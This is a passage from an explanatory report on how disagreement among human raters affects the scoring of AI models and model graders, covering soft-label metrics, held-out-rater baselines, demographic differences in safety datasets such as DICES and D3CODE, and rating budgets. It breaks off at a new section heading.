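| Task | Distance | Best system | Same distribution for every item | Random |
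|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, scored from 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.98 | 3.23 | 3.35 |
| Natural language inference (VariErr) | Manhattan, adapted for several labels | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The second-to-last column shows the scores of a baseline that predicts the most frequent distribution in the training data for every item. The systems improved on this baseline most on the dataset where the same four people had labelled all 500 items and explained their answers. Wasserstein scores depend on the length of the scale, so the results for sarcasm and for question pairs are not comparable.

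On irony, the best system's predicted shares were off by 21 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by 26 (half their Manhattan distances). The improvement looks weak, but there was limited room for more because each item had only about five raters. Even a perfect prediction of a larger population's shares would miss the votes of five random people by an average of 12 points on a 90–10 item and 19 points on a 50–50 one.

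A system can do better than this by learning how particular raters tend to answer. The three best systems overall predicted each rater's label and then combined the predictions into a distribution. Examples of a rater's earlier labels helped the winner a lot. However, all the raters in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether the systems could predict new raters' labels. Individual answers about irony were still hard to predict. The winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label.

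### Mixed results on model size

*Rethinking Ground Truth* tested models that can process video on 300 TikTok posts that the platform had removed, all about a 2024 German state election. The study used distances for three questions on which raters had low agreement: whether a post was intolerant, whether it was meant to amuse or provoke, and whether it encouraged reflection.

Larger models were not consistently better. On intolerance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.13 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 0.22 for the 27-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen 2.5 VL family, it was 0.10 for the 7-billion model and 0.15 for the 72-billion model, but the largest model was the best on the other two questions.

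The study's explanation is that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, which hurts when people are uncertain. The scoring may also have contributed. Each model's distribution came from only five answers to the same question, and Ni and colleagues found that repeated answers reveal less about disagreement than asking the model to state what share of people would give each answer. The study also grouped whole questions by Krippendorff's alpha, so its "disagreement" group can include individual posts on which everyone agreed.

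### Training on label distributions

A builder who wants a model to predict the distribution of human answers can also train it on such distributions. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on single labels makes models overconfident. For example, if people disagree about whether a blurry photo shows a cat or a dog, a model trained only on the label "cat" learns to be confident that the photo shows a cat.

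Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) found that when a large dataset had many careful labels for each item, training on label distributions gave better ordinary and soft scores than training on majority labels or expert keys. With fewer or poorer labels, combining distributions with single labels generally gave the best accuracy.

Relabelling a dataset with several people's answers can improve a model both by correcting wrong labels and by giving it the distribution of answers to learn from. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) measured these effects separately. On images of handwritten digits, almost all of the gain in accuracy came from the distributions rather than from corrected majority labels. The total gain was larger on a more ambiguous set of images.

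### Predicting disagreement without reproducing it

One objection to all of these scores is that an assistant answers one person at a time and has no need to imitate a population. Suppose people ask whether the 70–30 comment is toxic before posting it. An assistant that matched the human distribution would say yes to seven out of ten users and no to the other three, and might tell the same user different things on different days, which wouldn't help any of them decide whether to post the comment.

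The objection applies to reproducing disagreement but not to predicting it. The assistant could say that most people would find the comment toxic but about three in ten would not. That reply requires an accurate estimate of the distribution, even if every user gets the same reply. Reproducing and predicting disagreement also differ on questions with one right answer. A model should answer 5 cents to the bat-and-ball question, but it may also be able to predict that many people say 10.

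An evaluator can separately test how well a model answers and how well it predicts people's answers by asking for its own answer and for the share of people who would give each answer. The evaluator can then check the model's answer against the key or the set of defensible answers, and score the predicted shares by their distance from the actual ones. Asking the model the same question repeatedly and counting its answers mixes the two abilities, because a model that consistently gives the majority answer will look as if it predicted no disagreement.

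A model should reproduce the distribution of people's answers when it stands in for a group, as in a simulated survey. In most other uses, the builder has to decide what counts as a good answer. Madaan and colleagues ask whether a model should side with the majority when people are divided, and measuring the distance between distributions can't settle that question. A content moderation service might apply a fixed rule to every comment, or use the predicted split to send the most contested comments to a person.

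## Comparing model graders with people on contested items

Before letting a model grader replace human labelers, builders usually collect several human labels for each item in a sample, combine them, and report how often the grader matches the combined label. On contested items, that figure means little unless the builder also knows how often one person would match the combined label.

### What one person would score

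Suppose every item in a yes/no set splits the population 70–30, and a grader matches the majority label of five raters on 63% of the items. That is as well as a sixth person would do. The five raters' majority is the more popular answer 83.7% of the time, so the sixth person matches it with probability 0.70 × 0.837 + 0.30 × 0.163, or 63%.

| Split in the population | Two people agree | One person matches the majority of five others | Best possible grader matches that majority |
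|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 82% | 89% | 99% |
| 70–30 | 58% | 63% | 84% |
| 60–40 | 52% | 54% | 68% |
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When a grader is scored against the majority vote of five raters, low human agreement lowers the highest score it can expect. The best possible grader always gives the more popular answer, but five raters will sometimes vote for the other one. On items where people split 60–40, that grader would match the vote 68% of the time on average, compared with 54% for one person.

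Builders often compare a grader's agreement with the majority label to the agreement between pairs of people, which favors the grader. On items where people split 70–30, a grader that answered like one more random person would match the majority label of five people 63% of the time, while two people would agree with each other 58% of the time. The grader's number is higher only because a majority of five is less noisy than one person's answer, and so easier to match.

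### Grouping items by human agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, showed how much a single overall figure can hide. They grouped items by the share of raters who chose the majority label and compared graders with people in each group. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha for Claude 3 Sonnet on one of MultiNLI's two evaluation sets:

| Raters' votes | Share of pairs | People with each other | Grader with the majority label |
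|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The grader does much worse than people on pairs where people all agree and seems to do much better than people on pairs where they disagree, so overall it looks as good as people. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels make a grader appear to approximate the human majority.

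They also simulated a grader that picks labels at random, and found that it too can appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other when enough items are contested. Suppose a group contains only yes/no items on which two raters gave opposite answers. The raters' agreement on this group is zero, but a random grader matches one of them on every item, so it agrees with each rater on about half of the items. Any grader whose answers weren't used to choose the items has the same advantage.

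Selection distorts the unanimous group as well. People score a perfect 1.00 there by definition, which a new person would probably not achieve.

For rating scales, Elangovan and colleagues suggest pooling all items with the same median human score and comparing the spread of people's scores with that of the model grader's. This needs only a few ratings per item, but pooling can hide errors on individual items. When they compared ratings of the coherence of summaries this way, Mistral Large never gave the lowest score and hardly ever gave the highest, although more than 24% of the summaries had a median human score of 5.

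### Holding out each rater in turn

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, kept the grouping but added a fairer human reference. They reanalysed three software benchmarks, taking the grader that had done best in each original study:

| Task | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | 1 to 5 | GPT-4-turbo |
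| Rating commit messages, the notes programmers attach to a change | 400 | 6 | 0 to 4 | GPT-4 |
| Rating how readable code is | 124 | 9 | 1 to 5 | Mistral Large |

The method has four steps:

1. Sort the items into high, partial and low agreement. For commit messages, high means that all six scores are the same, partial that they span one point, and low that they span two or more.
2. Measure the grader's agreement with the median human score, using alpha.
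3. Hold out one rater and compare that person's scores with the median of the others. Repeat this for every rater and calculate one alpha from all the comparisons. This is the human reference.
4. Subtract the grader's alpha from the human reference, overall and in each group.

The choice of human baseline matters most for judgements of how well a commit message explains why the programmer made a change. Half of the 400 messages were in the low-agreement group. On these, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the raters' median. The raters had an alpha of 0.40 with each other, but a held-out rater had an alpha of 0.57 with the median of the rest. GPT-4's lead was therefore 0.24 (calculated before rounding) over the first human figure but 0.06 over the second, and the smaller lead could be due to chance.

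### A person who also beats the panel

The human reference removes the advantage of a less noisy target but not the effect of selection, because the same people's scores decide which items are contested. With six raters, He and colleagues could separate these roles by having three decide which commit messages were contested and the other three supply the scores for the comparison. Averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the first three, GPT-4 led by only 0.03 in scoring how well the messages explained why a change was made.

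GPT-4 still did better in one comparison, in which He and colleagues treated it as a seventh rater and compared it with individuals. Its average alpha with individual raters on the contested messages was 0.07 higher than the average between two people, a small but statistically significant difference. However, this comparison again used all six raters to select the messages.

GPT-4-turbo appeared to have a large lead over people in judging whether contested code summaries covered the code's content. Its alpha was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, in both cases 0.43 above a human reference of about zero. The summaries had only three raters, too few to divide into groups, so He and colleagues put a person in the grader's place. They held out each rater in turn and counted a summary as contested if the other two disagreed. The held-out person appeared to lead those two by 0.48 in Java and 0.39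 in Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead over the same two people was 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python.

The held-out person was an ordinary member of the panel, so selection alone can produce a lead of this size. GPT-4-turbo's lead is therefore not evidence of better judgement, but these results do not establish that it is worse than people on contested summaries either.

The way items were selected also exaggerated graders' failures on clear items. When only the other raters' scores determined which commit messages had high agreement, the held-out person's alpha fell from 1 to 0.93 for describing what had changed and to 0.76 for explaining why. GPT-4 still did significantly worse than the held-out person. On readability, the same check reduced Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement items from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer statistically significant.

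### Results for newer models

Comparisons over all items avoid the selection problem. He and colleagues also ran three models from 2026, all since overtaken by newer releases. The table gives alpha with the median human score:

| Judgement | Human reference | Original grader | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary covers the content, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
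| Summary covers the content, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Message describes what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Message explains why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code is readable | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Every model scored below the human reference, and the newer ones did not consistently improve on the original graders. He et al. reused the original studies' prompts word for word, so prompts designed for the newer models might have produced better results.

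Two methods in which several AI agents grade together matched the human reference on readability, with alphas of 0.52 and 0.46. But on whether messages explained why, one of them, SE-Jury, scored −0.04, compared with 0.78 for people.

To rank graders with one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It places a scorer that draws random scores at 0 and agreement between people at 1:

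HCA = sum of weight × (random distance − grader's distance) / sum of weight × (random distance − human distance)

Each distance is an average difference in points. The human distance is between pairs of raters, and the other two are from the raters' individual scores. An item's weight is its random distance minus its human distance, or 0 if that is negative. He and colleagues give an example with three items on a five-point scale, where the random scorer uses every score equally often:

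| Human scores | Random distance | Human distance | Weight | Grader's score | Grader's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.73 | 2.67 | 0 | any | not needed |

HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60, which puts the grader 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement.

The item with scores of 1, 3 and 5 does not affect the result. Across the benchmarks, 4% to 34% of items had zero weight, and the contested half of the "why" judgements received only 17% of the total weight. HCA is therefore useful for comparing graders where people largely agree, but it is another way of filtering out contested items. It also becomes unreliable when people agree little more than random scorers would. One agent method scored 1.13 on readability, but He and colleagues do not accept this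 as evidence that it judges readability better than people.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, also hold out one rater at a time, but their test ends in a yes or no. It asks whether a builder can justify using a model instead of recruiting another person:

1. Hold out a rater. On each item, count how many of the remaining raters gave the same answer as the grader, and how many gave the same answer as the held-out person.
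2. Calculate the share of items on which the grader did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more. The grader beats that person if its own share is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

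The allowance was 0.1 for online workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. Suppose a grader does at least as well as an expert on 75% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the grader on 90%. Subtracting the allowance lowers the expert's share to 70%, which is below the grader's 75%, so with enough items the grader wins the comparison. Passing the test therefore does not mean that a grader is as accurate as the people it replaces.

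Raw agreement is hard to interpret, as two results for GPT-4o show. On a task about how pairs of words are related, it matched the majority label 38% of the time but passed, beating four of eight online workers, who agreed with each other 33% of the time. On a comparison of chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts, who agreed with each other 66% of the time.

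Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and tests whether the panel's agreement gets meaningfully worse. Models passed in about half of the real cases.

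The alternative annotator test does not select contested items, so it avoids that source of false advantage. Calderon and colleagues compare graders by the average share of items on which a grader does at least as well as a person. But they prove that, for unordered labels, a grader that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect score, so the measure favours predicting the popular answer, as accuracy does. They recommend developing other methods for subjective tasks.

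### Letting raters mark every acceptable answer

These comparisons all ask raters for one answer, which can hide how many people would also accept another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested how badly this could mislead a builder choosing a grader.

A grader can match people's split of answers and still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose 30 of 100 people call a comment toxic and 70 do not, and a grader asked 100 times gives the same split. If 30% of the people who answered "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", that adds 21 people, so 51 of the 100 find "toxic" acceptable. If the grader never accepts both answers, it accepts "toxic" only 30 times out of 100. A platform that removes comments when at least half of people would accept "toxic" should remove this one, but it would leave the comment up if it relied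 on the grader.

Guerdan and colleagues let raters and graders mark every acceptable answer. For each answer, they squared the difference between the share of people who accepted it and the share of the grader's runs that did. They used this measure and the standard ones, which are based on single answers, to choose between nine models as graders on 11 tasks. They then tested how well the chosen models filtered content and estimated how common a property was. The standard measures sometimes led them to choose a grader that performed as much as 31% worse than the one chosen with their measure.

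That figure shows how large the error could be, not how large it usually is. The datasets recorded only one answer per person for each item, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted. They based the range of the simulations on the model graders' behavior. When a grader had judged a summary not fluent, the chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the grader. A builder may not need to collect every acceptable answer for the whole dataset. In the simulations, having both people's single choices and all the answers they would accept for 100 items worked almost as well.

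### Research proposals and scientific questions

Even specialists only partly agree on which research is promising. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, so the model covered 10 of the 27 percentage points between guessing and human performance.

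With so few pairs, even that lead over guessing is uncertain. A score of 60% means about 55 correct pairs, and random guessing would get at least that many right about 4% of the time. The more models are tested, the more likely it is that at least one reaches 60% by luck. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The original 60% may therefore have been partly luck, and the rerun gives no evidence that newer models are catching up with people.

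Agreement between people was much lower in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026). The study collected astronomy research questions that AI systems and simpler programs had generated from older papers. Raters then used later papers to decide whether scientists had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it independently without resolving it, or ignored it. Two people, one of them a professional annotator, and five models rated 90 items. Kappa was 0.17 between the two people, between 0.17 and 0.26 for each model with the professional annotator, and 0.60 between the leading models.

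A kappa of 0.17 between two people also limits the kappa a grader can reach with either of them. In the simple model behind cultural consensus theory, where raters either know the answer or guess, the kappa between two raters is the product of their competences. If the two people were equally competent, each would have a competence of √0.17, about 0.41, and a grader that knew every answer would reach a kappa of only 0.41 with either of them. If the professional annotator was the more competent of the two, the limit would be higher with that annotator.

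Mao attributes the low agreement to the answer categories rather than the graders, and recommends measuring agreement between people before scoring any grader against them. Checking the models only against each other would have made them look about three times as reliable as they were. Despite the low human agreement, the benchmark was still useful for comparing ways of generating questions. Mao's comparisons held up under three different graders, although the share of questions that counted as answered depended on who was judging.

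## Disagreement between groups of raters

When people split 50–50 on an item, every group may be evenly split, or two groups may each be nearly unanimous but disagree with each other. The overall label distribution is the same in both cases, so a benchmark builder can tell them apart only by recording who gave each answer.

### Dividing the spread

Suppose 50 people from group A and 50 from group B judge whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe. If p is the share who say yes, the variance of their answers is p × (1 − p), and it divides exactly into two parts:

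total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the groups' shares

| Share who say "unsafe" | Total | Within groups | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| A 100%, B 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the 70–30 case, the variance within each group is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Each group's share differs from the overall share of 0.5 by 0.2, so the variance between groups is 0.2², or 0.04. When groups differ in size, larger groups get more weight in both parts. Entropy similarly divides into the average entropy within groups and a remainder due to the differences between them.

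Even when the majorities of two groups give opposite answers, a person's group may be a weak predictor of their answer. If 70% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size answer "yes", 84% of the variance lies within the groups. Two people would disagree 42% of the time if they came from the same group and 58% of the time if they came from different groups.

Even when the raters within each group are evenly split, they may all hold firm views. Their views may differ by a trait nobody recorded, such as religion.

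### DICES

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) introduced DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) in *DICES Dataset*. The dataset has enough raters per item for researchers to look for differences between groups. Its conversations come from a collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply.

| | Larger set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
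| Where raters live | US and India | US |
| Raters recruited | 173 | 123 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Raters answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy in the chatbot's last reply. A "yes" to any question made that rater's overall rating "unsafe". Groups may therefore differ in their overall ratings because of different values or different knowledge of the facts.

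Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues, in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, examined one round of ratings in which 40 raters judged each of the 990 conversations. "Safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes on around a quarter of the conversations. A benchmark builder with only three to five raters per conversation could easily miss such a split.

Some votes were unstable. Nineteen people took part in two rounds four months apart, and 11 of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times. One did so 3,199 times, counting each question separately.

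In the smaller set, a trust and safety expert disagreed with the raters' majority label on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the reply unsafe and the majority called it safe. Using the expert's labels instead of the diverse panel's majority labels would therefore change about a third of the answer key.

### Age, gender and ethnicity in DICES

In one conversation from the smaller set, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. "Unsafe" was the choice of 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024, *Intersectionality in AI Safety*). At those rates, a panel made up only of White and Black raters would have no majority for "unsafe" if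 more than 58% of its members were White.

The difference between the two groups accounts for only about 11% of the variance among these 48 people. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly 2% of the time on an item this evenly divided, so a few of the 350 conversations might show one even if Black and White raters judged alike. History gives good reason to think this gap is real, but one conversation cannot establish a general pattern.

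Homan and colleagues therefore fitted multilevel models to 101,286 ratings by 252 people. In simplified form, the model is

rating = baseline + rater's own tendency + conversation's own tendency + effects of age, gender, ethnicity and education + noise

The term for each rater matters because 350 ratings from one strict person are not 350 independent pieces of evidence about that person's age group.

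Age had the clearest effect, with younger raters more likely to choose "unsafe". The estimates, graph and discussion all support this, though one sentence in the results states the opposite. Neither gender nor ethnicity had a clear effect alone. When the two were combined, East Asian women were less likely than White raters to choose "unsafe" and South Asian women were more likely, although the 95% interval for South Asian women just includes zero. The models with combinations predicted ratings about as well as the simpler ones.

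Other estimates rest on very few people. Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call a reply unsafe, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the data include only ten Indigenous raters. An earlier version of the paper, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), reported that Indigenous raters responded more strongly than White raters to the severity of a conversation, but this finding rests on the same ten people.

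The main table lists 49 estimates for age, gender, ethnicity, education and their combinations. Only three have a 95% interval that excludes zero, and chance alone could produce about two. The age effect is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the results for combinations are only suggestive. Multilevel models pull the estimates for small groups towards the average, and some researchers hope this avoids such false positives. According to the simulation study *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, it does so only under assumptions that are likely to fail.

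### D3CODE

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compared many more countries in *D3CODE*, a dataset of 4,554 English social media comments. Its 4,309 raters live in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each rater scored 40 comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale, and at least three raters from every region scored each comment. Earlier toxicity scores suggested that half of the comments would divide people, and another 40% mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. The dataset therefore probably contains more disagreement than ordinary comments would.

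One comment blames feminism for transgender athletes and students. Most raters in four regions found it offensive, and most in the other four did not. With so few raters per region, this pattern is weak evidence of a cultural divide. If people everywhere were evenly split on the comment, chance alone would divide the regions four to four 27% of the time.

The averages over all comments are more reliable. On a scale from 0 to 4, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), by the same team, reports average scores of 1.19 in the Arab region and 1.13 in Latin America, compared with 0.80 in both Oceania and a region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Differences between regions persisted after the team allowed for age, gender or socio-economic status. But individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in scores, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%.

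The raters also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, and Davani and colleagues conclude that these values matter far more than geography, which seems too strong. People who scored one point above their country's average on "care" (concern about harm to others) rated comments only 0.14 points more offensive. A one-point difference between countries' average care scores was associated with a larger difference in ratings, 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries this estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

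Agreement was low even within regions. Davani and colleagues divide the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest ratio of any region, 1.36, but its raters' agreement scores were only 0.14 with one another and 0.10 with outsiders, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

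### Differences that cancel out

Groups can differ little on average but widely on particular items. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B find one joke offensive, and the shares are reversed for a second joke. Both groups find the jokes offensive half the time on average, so a model that gives each group a single overall effect would show no difference between them. Yet group membership explains 36% of the variance in ratings of each joke.

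The figures in Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo's *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) may partly reflect this. They searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that report both raters' demographics and their geographic background, and found only eight, including DICES and D3CODE. They grouped countries into cultural zones, based largely on a worldwide survey of values. On average, demographics and cultural zones each explained about 5% of the differences between raters' overall tendencies.

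Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of items are culturally sensitive. A panel chosen without regard to culture would probably label these items safe, even though raters with one of four broad sets of cultural values judge them unsafe. Calling them missed hazards assumes that one group's judgement is enough to make content unsafe, and the data cannot justify that choice.

Language models did not reliably stand in for raters from different cultures, but fine-tuned models could help find the items on which those raters disagree. A benchmark builder could then use models to choose which items to pay a more diverse panel to rate.

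How much demographics matter also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared several datasets and found that demographics predicted ratings weakly in DICES but more strongly in ratings of doctor-patient conversations.

### Small groups and unrepresentative raters

Newer benchmarks record narrower groups of raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a set of safety ratings for AI-generated images with equal numbers of raters in each combination of demographic groups. Generation Z raters as a whole were barely more cohesive than chance would suggest, with a ratio of 1.03 on the measure used for D3CODE. Grouping raters by age alone would have hidden the greater cohesion among Black Generation Z raters, whose ratio was 1.38.

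However, each division leaves fewer people per group. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark in which local raters judge whether chatbot replies are safe and culturally appropriate, has 12 Indian raters in three language groups of four. If two groups of that size come from a single population that is evenly divided on an item, they will still have opposite majorities about 20% of the time by chance. The variance between them will also average 0.03 by chance, nearly as much as in the 70–30 case. DICES planned for about ten US raters in each combination of age and ethnicity, and a group of ten has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

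Even a large group of raters may not represent the population it is named after. D3CODE included only people who reported a high level of English, which probably excludes much of the public in countries such as Egypt and Vietnam. The nine raters for the Korean part of *Pluralis v0.1* have a median age of 27 and are co-authors of the paper. In the smaller DICES set, 25 of the 104 raters are White because the aim was to compare groups of similar size, so the overall majority label is not an estimate of what most Americans think. A builder can reweight groups to match their shares of the population, but this does not correct for differences between people who take on rating work and people who don't.

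Group results are also a poor guide to individuals. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looked for rules that distinguish demographic groups in DICES, and often found different rules that led to the same label. It warns against using group results to predict what any individual will value. Answers to more specific questions may be better predictors. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites a hate speech study in which people's social media use and whether they saw toxic content online as a problem greatly helped predict their labels, while gender and education did not.

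### Whose judgement should count

Even accurate group ratings would not settle which answer belongs in the answer key. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025, published 2026) argue in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that builders should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), not only as a way to improve models. They are writing about the preference data that developers use to train chatbots. They want builders to choose raters as carefully as survey researchers choose a sample, and to publish each rater's labels.

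*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive datasets, which record raters' own beliefs, from prescriptive datasets, in which raters apply one belief that the builder has written into the guidelines. It argues that builders should choose one approach based on what the dataset is for, and say which they chose. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation.

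These positions can conflict, because guidelines that worked perfectly would leave no variation to preserve. A short definition is unlikely to remove all variation. Half of the D3CODE raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the regional differences among them were smaller but still significant.

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues agree that disagreement can be informative, but object that researchers who preserve it often don't state the limits of acceptable disagreement. Someone might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". For hate speech, the limit is much harder to set. They suggest that builders state where each task falls on a spectrum from "democratic", where everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven". They count lived experience as a form of expertise.

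### A factual error common in one group

Suppose most raters in one group believe that antibiotics cure colds, and an item asks whether a chatbot that recommends them for a cold is giving sound medical advice. Fleisig and colleagues would want raters with medical training. In a prescriptive dataset, the guidelines could state that antibiotics don't cure colds. Under either approach, the answer key would say "no".

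A descriptive dataset would record the false belief. Its labels could help predict whom the advice would mislead, but they could not serve as the answer key.

Sincere false beliefs are harder for Xu and colleagues to handle. They exclude errors from the variation they want to preserve, but their examples of error are carelessness, misunderstood instructions and technical faults, none of which covers a sincere false belief. They need an additional rule that a mistaken belief about facts does not become a legitimate perspective by being common in a group.

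### A slur judged by its targets and by others

Suppose ten of 100 raters belong to the group that a slur targets. Nine of the ten call a comment hateful, as do 27 of the other 90. The majority label is "not hateful", by 64 votes to 36. If the two groups had equal weight, the average of their rates (90% and 30%) would be 60%, and the label would change to "hateful".

Publishing every label or building a descriptive dataset would show the conflict between groups of raters but not resolve it. A prescriptive dataset would resolve it only by having the guideline writers decide which answer raters should give.

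Fleisig and colleagues' idea of lived experience is more useful here because the targets may know something that the others don't. Homan and colleagues point out that coded racist language can seem completely safe to people who don't recognise it. If the 63 others who voted no didn't recognise the word, they made a factual error, and the builder should explain the word and ask them again. If they understand it and still disagree, the targets' experience is a reason to give the targets' answers more weight, though it does not prove them right. Davani and colleagues explicitly decline to treat any cultural group's labels as more "correct" than another's.

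Relying on the targets also has a cost, since it asks them to read more of the abuse aimed at them.

### A safety rule set by law

Suppose a law forbids chatbots from explaining how to buy a prescription drug without a prescription, and most raters see no harm in a reply that does so. If the benchmark tests compliance with that law, the prescriptive approach fits best, and the answer key should label the reply a "violation" whatever raters think of the law. Disagreement would then suggest that someone has made a mistake or that the rule is unclear.

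The wording of the question would still matter. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to say that something broke a rule, such as a dress code, than that it had the features the rule prohibited. A builder could therefore ask raters only whether the reply explains how to buy the drug, and use their answers to determine whether it breaks the law.

Xu and colleagues accept that some decisions need a single outcome, such as a court's binding ruling, which is decided by majority vote but issued with the dissenting opinions formally recorded. A benchmark could similarly score a legal question against one answer and publish the raters' individual labels beside it. The labels might show that the rule is hard to apply or unpopular, but a model would get no credit for giving a dissenting answer. Because laws differ between countries, the same question might need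 a different answer key in each one.

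## Choosing how many raters to use and which items to keep

A benchmark builder who can pay for 1,000 ratings could ask one person about each of 1,000 items, five people about each of 200, or 100 people about each of ten. More items cover more of the subject, and more raters per item give a better estimate of how people divide on each one. The best split depends largely on how the builder will score the models.

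### Simulating a rating budget

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested many such splits by simulation:

1. Draw a label distribution for each item, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", from a pattern fitted to a real dataset.
2. Draw the human answers to each item from its distribution. Draw model A's answers from the same distribution, so that A resembles people as closely as a model can.
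3. Distort the distributions and draw model B's answers from them, so that B is the worse model.
4. Score both models against the human answers and record the difference.
5. Mix the two models' answers at random and score them again, many times, to see how large a difference arises by chance.

A split counts as reliable if chance would produce a difference as large as the one in step 4 no more than 5% of the time. These are the smallest budgets that met this standard at a distortion level of 0.3:

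| Source of the patterns | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: raters per item | Total variation: raters per item for the narrowest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 7 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 5 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 8 |
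| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

On DICES, total variation needed roughly half as many ratings as accuracy did. The ratio is approximate because the simulated budgets jump from 250 to 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The conference version, *Forest vs Tree* (2026), has the same main conclusions.

### Why the metric matters

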